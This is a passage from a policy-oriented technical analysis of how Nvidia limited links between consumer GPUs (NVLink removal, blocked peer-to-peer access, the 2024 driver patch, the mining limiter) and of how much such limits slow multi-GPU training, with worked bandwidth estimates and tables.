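3. The two cards in each pair swap their finished halves over NVLink.

With the link, each card sends 37.5 MB over PCIe and 50 MB over NVLink, instead of 87.5 MB over PCIe. The whole operation takes about 2.1 milliseconds, compared with 2.7 milliseconds without the link. If the PCIe traffic has to go through main memory, the operation takes 3.2 milliseconds with the link and 5.5 milliseconds without it.

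At nominal speeds, removing the link from such a machine therefore lengthens the data exchange by between a third and 70 per cent. Training slows by less than that, because the cards also spend time computing and traffic between machines doesn't change. This is far short of the roughly fourfold slowdown that a cap must cause to make consumer cards a bad buy for mid-sized models.

### Why Nvidia dropped it

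Huang attributed the removal to chip area, and the design of the AD102 gives this explanation some support. The AD102 has 70 per cent more computing cores than the GA102 and 96 MB of cache instead of 6 MB. SemiAnalysis estimated that the same configuration, built from the GA102's blocks on the older manufacturing process, would have covered about 1,630 square millimetres, far too large for a practical chip. It assumed in its estimate for the new process that digital logic would shrink a lot and analogue circuits hardly at all. If NVLink's signalling circuits also hardly shrink, keeping them would have meant giving up more computing capacity with each new process.

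The sizes of the finished chips weaken the argument about chip area a little. PC Gamer's *This spectacular GB202 die shot* gives 628 square millimetres for the RTX 3090's chip, 609 for the RTX 4090's and 750 for the RTX 5090's. Nvidia made a smaller chip when it dropped the link, then a much larger one without bringing it back. Area still mattered because bigger chips cost more to make, but Nvidia had room for a link if it had wanted one. Chip area also can't explain why the RTX 3080 had no link, since it used the same chip as the RTX 3090, which had one.

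Falling demand explains the RTX 3080 better. Tom's Hardware wrote in 2018 that its readers rarely, if ever, still asked for SLI results. In *RTX A6000 ADA*, a later thread that belakampis1 started on Nvidia's developer forum, a staff member wrote that 99 per cent of end users would not use the link and that it would make the cards more expensive. He gave no source for the percentage, but it fits the state of games at the time.

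The same thread shows the weakness of this explanation, because it was about the professional cards, which also lost the link. Two RTX A6000s, the professional counterpart of the RTX 3090, could share 96 GB over NVLink. Their Ada successor has 48 GB and no link. One group of scientists wrote that they had made full use of the link for machine learning, and people in visual effects said they had needed it for large scenes. Nvidia's staff member suggested PCIe, cloud services or virtual GPUs instead. Demand had collapsed among gamers but not among these customers, who lost the link because their new cards also used the AD102.

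Several users in the thread accused Nvidia of protecting its data-centre sales. One argued that two linked Ada professional cards would have come close to an H100 at half the price. Nvidia had a motive, and it kept improving NVLink for data centres while removing it from cheaper cards. SemiAnalysis read the removal as a sign that Nvidia did not intend to push the Ada chips for multi-GPU data-centre work. But nobody has produced a statement or document in which Nvidia says it removed NVLink to protect data-centre sales, and the company sold linkable RTX 3090s alongside the A100 for two years.

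Nvidia could probably drop the link because few gamers wanted it, and doing so freed useful chip area. A wish to protect data-centre sales may have made the decision easier, particularly for the professional cards.

Nvidia's motive for removing the link matters to a regulator because it affects how stable the limit is. Nvidia would have little reason to fight a rule that requires what it already does. Such a rule would change nothing at first, but it would prevent Nvidia from bringing the link back, for instance to answer a competitor. In the trade Huang described, Nvidia used the space to make each card better at AI, so the change that weakened pairs of cards also made individual cards more capable.

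### Thick cards and the end of blowers

A card's size limits how many fit in one computer. Nvidia's own RTX 3090 and 3090 Ti cards take up three slots each, and some RTX 4090s take up four. One server seller told CRN that a three-slot card would not fit most rack-mounted servers. Most gaming cards also blow much of their hot air into the case, where it heats the neighbouring cards. For these reasons, Puget Systems called the RTX 3090 Ti a poor choice for machines with several cards. It recommended cards with a blower, a fan that pushes the hot air out through the back of the computer. Cards with blowers are usually only two slots thick.

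Gigabyte sold the Turbo, a two-slot RTX 3090 with a blower, for only a few months. CRN's *Gigabyte Axes GeForce RTX 3090 TURBO, Disrupting Partner Server Plans* reported in early 2021 that Gigabyte had discontinued it and that sellers had lost their back orders. The customers were mostly universities, government laboratories and other public bodies. Tom's Hardware's *GeForce RTX 3090 Blower GPUs Vanish Into Thin Air* (2021) found that Asus, MSI and Galax had also removed their blower versions. Asus kept its blower versions of the cheaper RTX 3080 and 3070.

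Tom's Hardware suspected that server makers had been buying these cards instead of Nvidia's more expensive models. Its article *Gigabyte Rains On Partners' Parade By Cancelling GeForce RTX 3090 Turbo* gave prices of close to $10,000 for the A100 and $1,499 for the RTX 3090. A seller told CRN that Nvidia wanted to push everyone towards the A100. Nvidia's spokesperson said GeForce cards were never designed for data centres, but that the company did not intend to prohibit smaller-scale research use.

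TechRadar's *Some Nvidia RTX 3090 GPUs could already be discontinued* raised other possible explanations, including the heat of the RTX 3090, which had made a blower cooler a surprising choice. Gigabyte did not comment and Galax gave no reason, so pressure from Nvidia is suspected but unconfirmed.

Whatever the reason cards are thick, their size doesn't stop a determined buyer. Chinese factories moved the processors and memory of RTX 4090s onto new boards with blower coolers, which cut cards that took up as many as four slots down to two (Windows Central, *Chinese GPU recycling factories have a workaround*). One factory reportedly handled more than 4,000 cards in December 2023 (Tom's Hardware, *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*). Factories have since done the same with the RTX 5090. Thick cards inconvenience a university that wants one server,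 but a company that wants thousands of cards can pay to have them rebuilt.

### What a physical limit can and cannot do

A driver cannot add NVLink to a chip that Nvidia built without the necessary circuits. The 2024 patch that opened direct access between RTX 4090s worked because the cards still had a PCIe connection.

A limit on the board is easier to reverse than one in the chip. If Nvidia left the connector off the RTX 3080 but did not disable the link inside the chip, a factory that already makes new boards could, in principle, add the connector. To prevent this, a rule would have to require the chipmaker to leave the circuits out of the chip or disable them permanently.

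Leaving out the NVLink circuits affects every product that uses the chip, as buyers of professional cards found in 2022. To spare those buyers, a regulator would have to let Nvidia permanently disable the circuits on consumer cards instead, or expect it to design a separate chip.

Removing the link also takes effect slowly. The stolen data showed that Nvidia had decided on the removal by February 2022, about eight months before the RTX 4090 went on sale, and it probably made that decision much earlier. A rule adopted now would first apply to a later generation of cards and would not affect the cards people already own, including the RTX 3090s still in use.

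A stronger hardware cap would have to restrict the PCIe slot, because all the remaining routes between cards pass through it. It could do this by reducing the number of lanes, which PCIe speed depends on. Nvidia's cheapest chips generally have 8 lanes instead of the usual 16, and SemiAnalysis expected the same of the smallest Ada chip. An RTX 4090 with 8 lanes would transfer 16 GB/s in each direction, half its present rate.

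Every game uses the PCIe slot, unlike NVLink, because the computer sends textures and other data through it. Cutting the slot's speed enough to cripple a cluster could therefore slow games as well. Each new PCIe generation doubles the speed of a lane, so a rule would have to limit the total speed rather than the number of lanes.

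## Switching off peer-to-peer access in software, and the 2024 patch that restored it

Without NVLink, the fastest remaining route between two RTX 4090s is peer-to-peer access over PCIe, which Nvidia blocks in the driver. A manufacturer can add such a limit late and cheaply, without changing a chip that it also uses in professional cards. But the driver runs on the buyer's computer, so the buyer can replace it.

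### How GeForce cards lost P2P

Nvidia removed P2P from its consumer cards over several generations. According to Tom's Hardware, the GTX 10 series could still use it over PCIe. The RTX 20 series could use it only over an NVLink bridge. Tom's Hardware concluded from tests by Puget Systems that the RTX 30 series had no P2P at all, but this is probably true only of PCIe. The RTX 3090 could take a bridge, and a contributor to Nvidia's developer forum wrote in *Direct GPU <-> GPU communication does not seem to work properly* that most recent GeForce cards lack P2P unless they have one. The RTX 4090 had no bridge connector, so it had no supported way to use P2P.

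Some buyers found this out only after building their machines. An academic on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, said they knew of several laboratories that had bought RTX 4090s without realising that Nvidia had restricted P2P between them.

### Drivers that reported P2P as available

Early drivers for the RTX 4090 made things worse by reporting P2P as available when it didn't work. In November 2022, a month after the card went on sale, someone who owned two wrote on Nvidia's forum that Nvidia's own test programs failed. By January 2023, users of PyTorch, a software library for training neural networks, were describing the same fault in *DDP training on RTX 4090 (ADA, cu118)*. Training worked on one card but hung on two, and some computers froze entirely.

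One user in that thread copied five random numbers directly from one card to the other and got five zeros. When he sent them through main memory, they arrived intact. He repeated the test with five new numbers, and the direct copy produced the five numbers from the first test. Apparently the data never arrived, and the program read whatever was already in the second card's memory. This kind of error is more dangerous than a crash because a training run could continue for some time on wrong numbers.

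Several users got their jobs running by switching P2P off in NCCL, Nvidia's all-reduce library, so that it fell back on host staging. One of them had spent more than 80 hours looking for the fault on machines with four and seven cards. His company, which used AI to model human antibodies, couldn't afford A100s or H100s. He complained that the cards now exchanged data at only about 2 GB/s, although the all-reduce test he later posted shows about 8 GB/s. Forum reports like these are good evidence that something failed, but their speed figures need checking.

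Puget Systems tested more carefully on two machines, one with an AMD processor and one with an Intel. It ran the same programs on pairs of RTX 4090s, RTX 3090s and RTX 6000 Adas, the professional counterpart of the RTX 4090. When Nvidia released a corrected driver in the spring of 2023, Puget Systems repeated most of the tests on the RTX 4090s.

| Test on two RTX 4090s, AMD machine | Driver that reported P2P as available | Driver that reported it as off |
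|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's P2P test | Wrong data | Skipped, no P2P |
| Bandwidth between the cards, both directions | 54 GB/s | 31 GB/s |
| Training an image model in TensorFlow | Hung | 2,602 images per second |
| Training a small language model in PyTorch | Failed | Finished in 77 seconds |
| Linpack, a standard test of arithmetic speed | Ran | Crashed |

Most of the faults also appeared on the Intel machine, so the processor was not the main cause. The exception was the TensorFlow job, which hung on the AMD machine but ran on both cards in the Intel machine. The two RTX 3090s passed every test, and the driver correctly reported that they had no P2P.

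With the faulty driver, the RTX 4090s moved data at the speed expected of P2P over PCIe 4.0, but to the wrong place. The cards were therefore physically capable of P2P at that speed, which became important a year later.

### What Nvidia said

Months after the first complaint, an Nvidia employee answered it in *Standard nVidia CUDA tests fail with dual RTX 4090 Linux box*. He said the engineers had told him that "Peer to Peer is not supported on 4090." In Nvidia's view, the driver had wrongly reported P2P as available, and future drivers would report it as unavailable. Driver 525.105.17, which Puget Systems tested in April 2023, reported it that way. Puget Systems wrote that Nvidia intended P2P to be unavailable on GeForce cards.

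Owners were relieved that the cards now gave correct results, but some were unhappy with the speed. In later posts in *Standard nVidia CUDA tests fail with dual RTX 4090 Linux box*, one user reported that a third card barely increased throughput over two. Another trained language models across four cards without trouble, but an image model lost about 80 per cent of its speed after two minutes. He blamed the missing P2P, but nothing he posted establishes that, and a slowdown that begins after two minutes could have other causes.

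Drivers in Nvidia's 545 series again falsely reported P2P as available, and the owner of two RTX 4070 Ti Supers found that copies between his cards failed. Nvidia staff confirmed that the whole series had the fault, said the 535 and 550 series reported P2P correctly, and declined to fix 545. A regulator who relied on a driver limit would have to test every release, because the manufacturer can accidentally undo or break the limit.

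Nvidia has kept the policy for the RTX 50 series. When a user asked in *P2P issue using two RTX 5090 GPUs* whether the card supported P2P, Nvidia staff replied that it didn't and that buyers who wanted it should look at professional and data-centre cards.

None of these replies included a reason. Tom's Hardware suspected that Nvidia wanted to protect its more expensive products. The RTX 6000 Ada uses the same AD102 chip as the RTX 4090 and supports P2P. Puget Systems confirmed this, with speeds of up to 51 GB/s in both directions combined. The RTX 6000 Ada cost $6,800 at the time, compared with $1,599 for the RTX 4090. The price gap makes the suspicion more plausible, and it is hard to think of a technical reason for treating the two cards differently.

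### The patch of April 2024

In April 2024, George Hotz, known for hacking the iPhone and the PlayStation 3, published a modified driver that enabled P2P between RTX 4090s. He leads the development of tinygrad, an open-source library for running and training neural networks. His company sells the tinybox, a computer with six graphics cards, so he had a commercial interest in making consumer cards work well together. He explained on Hacker News that the tinybox has six cards because its processor has enough PCIe lanes for eight full-width connections, and storage and networking use two.

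The modified driver, tinygrad's *open-gpu-kernel-modules*, is a publicly available version of Nvidia's own code. Its example showed more than 50 GB/s between two cards, which must be the total for both directions because it exceeds the one-way limit of PCIe 4.0. Puget Systems had measured a similar speed, 54 GB/s, with the faulty driver, but that driver did not deliver the data where it should have gone. One early user of the modified driver complained of getting only about 40 GB/s.

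#### Why it was possible

In a later bug report, *RTX4090 and RTX4060Ti no P2P*, Ivan04012025 (2025) asked why the patch didn't work on his pair of cards. Other users replied by quoting at length an explanation that appears to be tinygrad's own.

Each PCIe device offers a range of addresses, and anything another device writes there ends up in the first device's memory. Graphics cards used to offer only a small window onto their memory, so Nvidia built separate hardware, called a mailbox, through which cards could exchange data. On the RTX 4090, the mailbox is either missing or disabled. The early drivers sent data to it anyway, which explains the zeros.

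However, the RTX 4090's window is a second way to reach the card's memory, because it is large enough to cover all of it. This feature, called Resizable BAR, lets the computer's processor reach the whole memory at once, which speeds up some games. The H100 has a form of P2P that uses a large window and needs no mailbox, and the driver that Nvidia published included the code for it. Hotz applied that code to the RTX 4090 and changed it so that the sending card treats the other card's memory as if it were part of the computer's main memory.

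Nvidia publishes the source code of its Linux kernel modules, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system's core, with every release. It recommends these open modules on all cards that support them, and its license lets anyone change and redistribute the code. Hotz therefore didn't have to break encryption or reverse-engineer a closed program. A Hacker News participant who had followed the work said it took a few hours of experimenting with a driver. This may understate the skill involved, but nobody in the discussion described a long project.

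Nvidia seems to have restricted P2P on the RTX 4090 in hardware as well, although the case is usually described as a software restriction on capable hardware. The hardware restriction disabled the mailbox but left a second P2P path open. A rule that only told manufacturers to disable P2P in hardware might be met by switching off the mailbox, which would not have stopped this patch.

Closing the remaining path in hardware is harder. Removing the large window would slow some games. Blocking the sending card is also difficult because the patched card treats the other card's memory like main memory, and it needs access to main memory for ordinary work. The chip would need a reliable way to tell the two apart, even though the computer's owner controls how addresses are assigned.

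### Later versions for the RTX 3090 and RTX 5090

Hotz thought the patch should work on the RTX 3090 if the card's firmware supported the large window, which most manufacturers had added through updates. But within days of the release, one user reported illegal memory accesses on RTX 3090s and another reported poor performance over NVLink. Machines with mixed cards have also had problems. Ivan04012025's RTX 4090 and RTX 4060 Ti couldn't reach each other, and another user in his thread knew of a machine whose four RTX 4090s worked only after its owner disabled a professional card installed alongside them.

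Support for the RTX 5090 took longer. In early 2025 a participant in the forum thread about the card noted that tinygrad's version of the patch covered the RTX 40 series but not yet the 50 series. Other programmers have since maintained the patch, and by 2026 at least one user had it running on two RTX 5090s with driver 610.43.03. *Dual RTX 5090 TP=2*, his post on the forum of vLLM, a program for serving language models, reports that stock software had listed P2P as unavailable on his machine. With the patch, the cards exchanged data at about 14 GB/s, compared with about 2 GB/s through main memory.

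Even 14 GB/s is less than a quarter of what a PCIe 5.0 slot can carry in one direction, and serving speed rose or fell by a few per cent. The data passed his integrity check this time, but he warned that connecting a display to one of the cards had corrupted transfers on the same machine under other conditions.

His machine also shows that disabling P2P doesn't hold transfers to any particular speed. On a workstation motherboard without P2P, Puget Systems measured 31 GB/s in both directions combined, or about 15 GB/s each way, which is more than the patched RTX 5090s reached. The effect of a P2P ban therefore depends heavily on the computer around the cards, and a company building thousands of machines can choose computers that transfer data quickly without P2P.

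The patch is also limited to Linux, so the many owners who run Windows cannot use it. Its maintainers have to adapt it to each driver version they want to support. Programs may also query Nvidia's unmodified libraries, which still list the cards as unsupported, and therefore not use P2P. These obstacles matter more to someone with two cards at home than to a company with 30,000, which can choose one driver version, test it thoroughly and install it everywhere.

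### What Nvidia did about it

Nvidia does not seem to have responded publicly to the patch. On Hacker News, some commenters expected Nvidia to move the restriction into firmware on later cards, and one worried that an update might also burn fuses in the chip to stop owners returning to older firmware. Neither step seems to have blocked P2P on the RTX 5090, since a modified driver still enabled it in 2026. Nvidia has also kept publishing its source code, and a post recommending tinygrad's version appeared on Nvidia's developer forum.

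Nvidia would probably have done more to enforce this limit if it really needed it. Few people use the patch, which is unsupported, and large customers who can afford data-centre cards still prefer them when they can get them, so Nvidia may see little to gain from fighting it. Nvidia even encourages people to pair consumer cards for AI at home, and on one of its developer pages it advertises up to about 1.8 times the computing performance from two RTX cards using tensor parallelism. A restriction that deters most serious buyers is good enough if Nvidia's purpose is to keep them on its professional products, but it would not be enough for a government trying to stop a determined developer.

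### The Ethereum mining limiter

Nvidia put much more effort into its Ethereum mining limiter, which it introduced with the RTX 3060 in February 2021, when miners were buying so many cards that gamers had trouble finding them. The limiter detected the mining calculation and cut its speed by about half. Nvidia brought out separate cards for miners at the same time, so the limiter also split its market between gamers and miners.

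The limiter combined the chip, the card's firmware and the driver. Nvidia said at the launch that the three verified one another, so changing the driver alone would not remove the limit. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia itself released a test driver that lifted the limit in some configurations. The company withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it.

Nvidia then put a revised limiter on new versions of several RTX 30 cards from May 2021. By late summer, makers of mining software had recovered around 70 per cent of the full mining speed, and in May 2022 they recovered practically all of it. Owners didn't have to alter the cards. In September 2022 Ethereum stopped using mining, and the limiter lost its importance.

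AleksandarK's *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code, Firmware, and Hash Rate* reported that the group that stole Nvidia's data in early 2022 threatened, as leverage, to publish a way around the hash rate limiter. The stolen data included source code for drivers and firmware. A limit that relies on secret code is vulnerable to this kind of theft, though a properly designed signature still holds if the thieves get the code but not the key.

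The mining limiter held for 15 months on a generous count, and was fully effective for much less. Galaxus's judgement that it put off large miners for almost a year seems fair. The P2P restriction on the RTX 4090 lasted about as long, from the corrected driver of April 2023 to the patch of April 2024, but the two durations are hard to compare because the restrictions faced such different pressure. Miners earned money from every card every day and attacked the limiter from the start. Far fewer people wanted P2P on a gaming card, and a capable programmer bypassed the restriction soon after taking an interest in it.

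Unlike a limit on P2P, the mining limiter had to recognise one kind of calculation among everything a card might do, so miners could look for versions that it restricted less. A P2P limit blocks a route for all data, so it doesn't have to recognise AI training. That is an advantage for a cap because training can look much like other scientific work.

### The data-centre clause in the driver licence

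Nvidia also imposes a legal restriction, because its GeForce driver licence bans data-centre use. A card is of little use for AI without Nvidia's software, so the ban could in theory apply to almost everyone who builds a cluster from GeForce cards.

The clause is a poor match for an aggregation cap because it depends on where the cards are and doesn't mention how they are connected. A company could run a hundred linked cards in an office without breaking the terms, but not a single card in a server hall. The clause is also not mainly about driver changes like Hotz's patch. Nvidia's license for its kernel modules lets people modify them, although users still need the rest of the driver, which remains proprietary.

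Nvidia does not seem to enforce the clause in court. No lawsuit against a buyer seems to have become public, despite the server conversions in China and io.net's published results from RTX 4090 clusters. A Hacker News commenter thought that Nvidia considered AI servers built from consumer cards a licence violation, but that Hotz had never been afraid to make a company prove its terms in court.

The clause may still have an effect through informal pressure. Server makers and cloud companies depend on Nvidia for their supply of data-centre cards and have good reason not to annoy it. The withdrawal of blower-style RTX 3090s could be an example, if the suspicions about it are right. This influence is strongest over established firms and weakest over buyers who get cards through intermediaries and have no relationship with Nvidia to lose, which is the opposite of what governance needs.

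### Ranking the layers

The remaining layer is firmware, the software stored on the card itself. Nvidia signs it cryptographically, so the card runs only versions that Nvidia has approved. This has held up well against individual programmers. When the developer terminatorul wanted to add Resizable BAR to older GeForce cards, the signature prevented him from changing their firmware. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Turing graphics cards get Resizable BAR support*, he added the feature by modifying the motherboard's firmware instead.

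A fuse is a tiny connection in the chip that the manufacturer can permanently break, for instance to disable a circuit in the cheaper version of a product. A Hacker News commenter suggested repairing a broken fuse with a focused ion beam, a laboratory instrument that can cut and rebuild wiring on a chip. That might work on a single sample but would be impractical for thousands of cards.

From hardest to easiest to reverse, the layers are:

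| Layer | What it takes to reverse | Experience so far | Can it reach cards already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip, with the circuit left out | Designing and making another chip | Nobody has restored NVLink to an RTX 4090 | No |
| Fuse | Laboratory work on every chip | No known reversal on GeForce cards at scale | Only if the chip has fuses that an update can burn |
| Signed firmware | Nvidia's key, or a flaw in how the card checks it | Held on older GeForce cards, but a developer went around it | Yes, if owners install the update |
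| Driver | One skilled programmer, then upkeep for new versions | P2P on the RTX 4090 fell after a year | Yes, but owners can keep old drivers |
| Licence | Ignoring it | Widespread use in data centres, no known lawsuit | Yes, through new terms, if anyone enforces them |

The order between the chip and the fuse hardly matters in practice. The large gap is between the fuse and the methods ranked below it, because reversing a fuse costs money for every card. A driver patch costs the same whether it goes on two cards or 30,000, and whoever writes it can give it away. Signed firmware falls in between, because it is difficult to defeat but one flaw or leaked key would unlock every card of the same kind.

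The ranking holds only for limits that block every route. Nvidia's mining limiter relied on the chip, the firmware and the driver, and mining software got around it without changing any of them. On the RTX 4090, disabling the mailbox in hardware didn't prevent peer-to-peer access once Hotz used the large window.

The fuse looks like the best place for an aggregation cap because it spares the professional cards made from the same chip. It would have to block direct transfers through both the large window and the mailbox, and nobody has shown that this is possible without slowing games. Even then, developers could use host staging to train on the cards at whatever speed the motherboard allows.

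## Estimating how much training slows without the links

Cards without fast links lose time waiting for each other's data. The slowdown depends on how long each exchange takes and how long the cards compute between exchanges, so a designer can estimate it with simple arithmetic before anyone builds a cap. Owners and researchers have also timed consumer cards with and without fast links, and their results show where the estimates hold. A cap would have to slow the cards roughly fourfold to make them a bad buy for mid-sized training.

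### The formula

In a ring all-reduce over N cards, each card sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the data. If S is that size and B is the rate at which a card can send while it also receives, the exchange takes

T = 2(N − 1)/N × S/B

With two cards the fraction is 1, so T is S/B. With eight cards it is 1.75, and it never exceeds 2. The exchange therefore takes at most twice as long as with two cards, however many are added, as long as B doesn't fall.

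The hard part is choosing B, which can be well below the slot's nominal speed. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes training a two-billion-parameter language model on RTX 5090s at Tsinghua University. In the servers used, one card could send data to another through main memory at 31.5 GB/s. When both cards sent at once, their combined speed was only 32 GB/s, or about 16 GB/s each. Every card in an all-reduce sends and receives at the same time, so the lower figure is the right one for B. NCCL's own test confirms this, with 16.33 GB/s for four cards attached to one processor and 14.75 GB/s for all eight cards in the server. With P2P enabled through a modified driver, the same tests gave 46.31 and 27.34 GB/s.

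The formula leaves out the start-up delay. A ring has 2(N − 1) rounds, and each adds a delay, which Luo and colleagues measured at 14.3 microseconds through main memory and 0.4 microseconds with P2P. With two cards, the delay is longer than the sending time for messages smaller than about half a megabyte through main memory, or about 45 KB with P2P. Gradients are thousands of times larger, so training depends mostly on bandwidth. The delay matters more when a model is generating text, because the messages are much smaller.

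### Two cards and a billion parameters

Suppose two cards train a model with one billion parameters by data parallelism. At two bytes per parameter, the gradients take up 2 GB. Each card processes 16,384 tokens per step, and training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so each card performs about 98 trillion operations per step. A card that sustains 40 trillion operations per second finishes a step in about 2.5 seconds.

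The two RTX 5090s in *Dual RTX 5090 TP=2* exchanged data at 14.1 GB/s with P2P and usually at 1.9 GB/s through main memory. At those rates, exchanging the gradients takes 0.14 seconds with P2P and 1.05 seconds without it. With the RTX 3090's NVLink, which runs at 56.25 GB/s in each direction, the exchange would take 0.04 seconds.

The whole step then takes 2.49 seconds over NVLink, 2.60 seconds with P2P and 3.51 seconds through main memory. That is 4 per cent longer with P2P than over NVLink, and 41 per cent longer through main memory. Over NVLink, two cards do 1.97 times as much work as one, compared with 1.89 times with P2P and 1.40 times through main memory.

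This calculation assumes that the cards stop computing while they exchange data. Training software can avoid some of the wait by sending the gradients of the last layers while the cards still compute those of the earlier ones. In the best case, most of the 1.05 seconds would overlap with the computing, so 41 per cent is close to the upper limit for this job on this machine.

The result also depends on how fast the cards compute, and 40 trillion operations per second is a modest rate. Luo and colleagues sustained a median of 238 trillion on each RTX 5090 by doing most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. At that speed the computing takes 0.4 seconds, and the step through main memory takes more than three times as long as the step over NVLink. A fixed bandwidth cap therefore slows training by a larger factor as cards get faster.

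### Exchanging gradients less often

Developers can process several batches and add up the gradients on each card before exchanging them. With four batches per update, the computing takes 9.8 seconds, but the gradients still take up 2 GB. The update takes 9.87 seconds over NVLink, 9.97 seconds with P2P and 10.88 seconds through main memory. The slowdown from using main memory instead of NVLink falls from 41 per cent to 10 per cent.

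Beyond some point, the model learns less per token as each update processes more text. Real training runs still use much larger batches than this example. Luo and colleagues processed about 6.3 million tokens per update on 24 cards in the first phase of training, or 262,144 per card, which is 16 times the load of a single step in the example.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much a ban on P2P would slow training. The first phase covered 438.8 billion tokens in 10.43 days, or one update every 12.9 seconds. The gradients of a two-billion-parameter model take up 4 GB. At the all-reduce speeds that Luo and colleagues measured, eight cards in one server would need 0.47 seconds to sum them without P2P and 0.26 seconds with it. The difference is less than 2 per cent of the time per update, so a ban would hardly have slowed this kind of training inside one machine, even though enabling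 P2P nearly doubled the all-reduce speed in these servers.

### Tensor parallelism and mixture-of-experts models

Under tensor parallelism, the traffic grows with the number of tokens. A model with 20 layers that are 2,048 numbers wide has about a billion parameters. If two cards split this model and process 32,768 tokens together, each still computes for about 2.5 seconds. Each layer requires four all-reduces of 134 MB, so each card sends 10.7 GB per step, more than five times the size of the gradients.

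The step takes 2.65 seconds over NVLink and 8.1 seconds through main memory at 1.9 GB/s, three times as long. A single card would finish the same 32,768 tokens in 4.9 seconds, so adding a second card without NVLink makes training slower. Processing more batches per update doesn't help, because every extra token adds activations to transfer.

Mixture-of-experts models slow down for a different reason. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, but send each token through only a few, so they have many more parameters than they use for any one token. Suppose a model has four billion parameters but uses one billion per token. The computing time stays at about 2.5 seconds, but the gradients grow to 8 GB because training adjusts all the experts. When the gradients pass through main memory at 1.9 GB/s, the step takes 2.6 times as long as over NVLink.

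Accumulating gradients does help here, but only while each card can hold the whole model. Training this model would take at least 32 GB, all the memory an RTX 5090 has. With a larger model, developers have to spread the experts over several cards. In every layer that has experts, the cards then send tokens to the cards that hold the right experts and collect the results. This traffic grows with the number of tokens, as the activations do in tensor parallelism.

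The table compares the four jobs. The last column uses the 16 GB/s per card that Luo and colleagues' measurements imply for host staging in a well-built server.

| Job on two cards | NVLink, 56 GB/s | P2P, 14.1 GB/s | Main memory, 1.9 GB/s | Main memory, 16 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, one batch per update | 2.49 s | 2.60 s | 3.51 s | 2.58 s |
| Data parallelism, four batches per update | 9.87 s | 9.97 s | 10.88 s | 9.96 s |
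| Tensor parallelism | 2.65 s | 3.22 s | 8.11 s | 3.13 s |
| Mixture of experts, data parallelism | 2.60 s | 3.03 s | 6.67 s | 2.96 s |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, warns that tensor parallelism is "extremely slow" on consumer cards without NVLink. It lists PCIe at 32 GB/s and the H100's NVLink at 900 GB/s, 28 times as fast. However, the PCIe figure counts one direction and the NVLink figure counts both. When both are counted the same way, NVLink is 14 times as fast.

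For two cards, the table supports the warning only if main memory is as slow as 1.9 GB/s. In a well-built server, tensor parallelism takes 18 per cent longer through main memory than over the old consumer NVLink. The warning is more accurate for larger groups. If eight cards split the example model and each keeps the same amount of computing, a step takes about 7.5 seconds at the 14.75 GB/s that Luo and colleagues measured without P2P, compared with about 2.6 seconds over an H100's NVLink. The gap is narrower for larger models.

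Developers can also avoid the problem. Luo and colleagues used no tensor parallelism because bandwidth between their cards was limited. They combined data parallelism with short pipelines and put each pipeline's cards close together in the same server, so that only small amounts of data crossed the slowest paths.

### How slow host staging is

The 1.9 GB/s figure comes from one machine, and its owner did not describe how he measured it. Puget Systems' workstation reached about 15 GB/s each way without P2P, and the servers at Tsinghua nearly matched that in an all-reduce. The same restriction therefore slows the data-parallel example by 41 per cent on one machine and 4 per cent on another. In the table, host staging in a good server is faster than P2P on the machine with the two RTX 5090s.

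Hardware explains part of the spread. Many consumer motherboards give the second card only a few PCIe lanes, and slow main memory delays every copy. Software also matters because it determines how much the two copies overlap and how long the cards wait for each other. In *Memcpy based P2P communication for pipeline parallelism instead NCCL*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, a researcher with eight RTX 3090s showed that when one card in a pipeline sends its results through NCCL in the wrong order, the next card can't start computing until an unrelated transfer has finished.

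Luo and colleagues warn that some processors, often cheaper models, are poor at forwarding data between slots. When many cards use P2P at once on such a machine, traffic can become so congested that host staging is faster.

### Training tests with and without the fast route

*8-Bit Approximations for Parallelism in Deep Learning* (2015) used the same reasoning for AlexNet, an image model with 60 million parameters. One card took less than 100 milliseconds for a full pass, while four cards needed 128 milliseconds just to exchange their gradients at 7 GB/s, so four cards would have been slower than one. That estimate assumed an inefficient exchange method, and a ring all-reduce would have cut the exchange to about 48 milliseconds.

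Most measurements on GeForce and similar cards come from owners and sellers, and there seem to be no peer-reviewed comparisons of training on the same consumer cards with and without fast links. The 2019 paper *Evaluating Modern GPU Interconnect* measured the delay for the shortest messages between two cards joined by the NVLink version of SLI, which was about 8 microseconds over the link and 13 over PCIe. A card took 5 microseconds to reach its own memory, so the link removed well over half of the extra delay of reaching the other card.

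The Nvidia forum post *Using NVlink bridge makes big impact on the training speed* gives one owner's timings of an image model on two RTX 2080s, Nvidia's second-best GeForce gaming card of 2018. One card processed 450 images per second. Two cards processed 535 over PCIe and 830 over NVLink, which enabled P2P. The model had an unusually large last layer, with 200,000 to 300,000 outputs, so it had many parameters for the amount of computing. Like the mixture-of-experts case, it is the kind of model that the links help most.

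If two cards would have processed 900 images per second without any waiting, these numbers imply that the exchange took about eight times as long over PCIe as over NVLink. The RTX 2080's NVLink connection carries 25 GB/s in each direction, so PCIe would have carried about 3 GB/s if bandwidth caused all of the waiting.

In a similar test described in Hugging Face's *Custom hardware for training*, training the language model GPT-2 on a small sample of text took 101 seconds with NVLink and 131 seconds with P2P turned off, or 30 per cent longer. BOINC AI's copy of the page lists two 24 GB Titan RTX cards and a pre-release version of PyTorch 1.8, which dates the test to around early 2021.

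After the RTX 4090 came out in October 2022, the hardware seller Lambda tested a pair of them in its *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 vs RTX 3090 Deep Learning Benchmark*. Most models trained nearly twice as fast on two cards as on one, and the weakest result Lambda singled out was a speedup of about 1.7 times, for the language model BERT. Two RTX 4090s without NVLink were consistently faster than two RTX 3090s with it, mainly because each card was faster, so a buyer upgrading from the older pair would not have noticed the missing link. It is unclear which route the data took between the cards, because drivers at that time reported P2P as available when it didn't work, and Lambda measured speed rather than the quality of the trained models.

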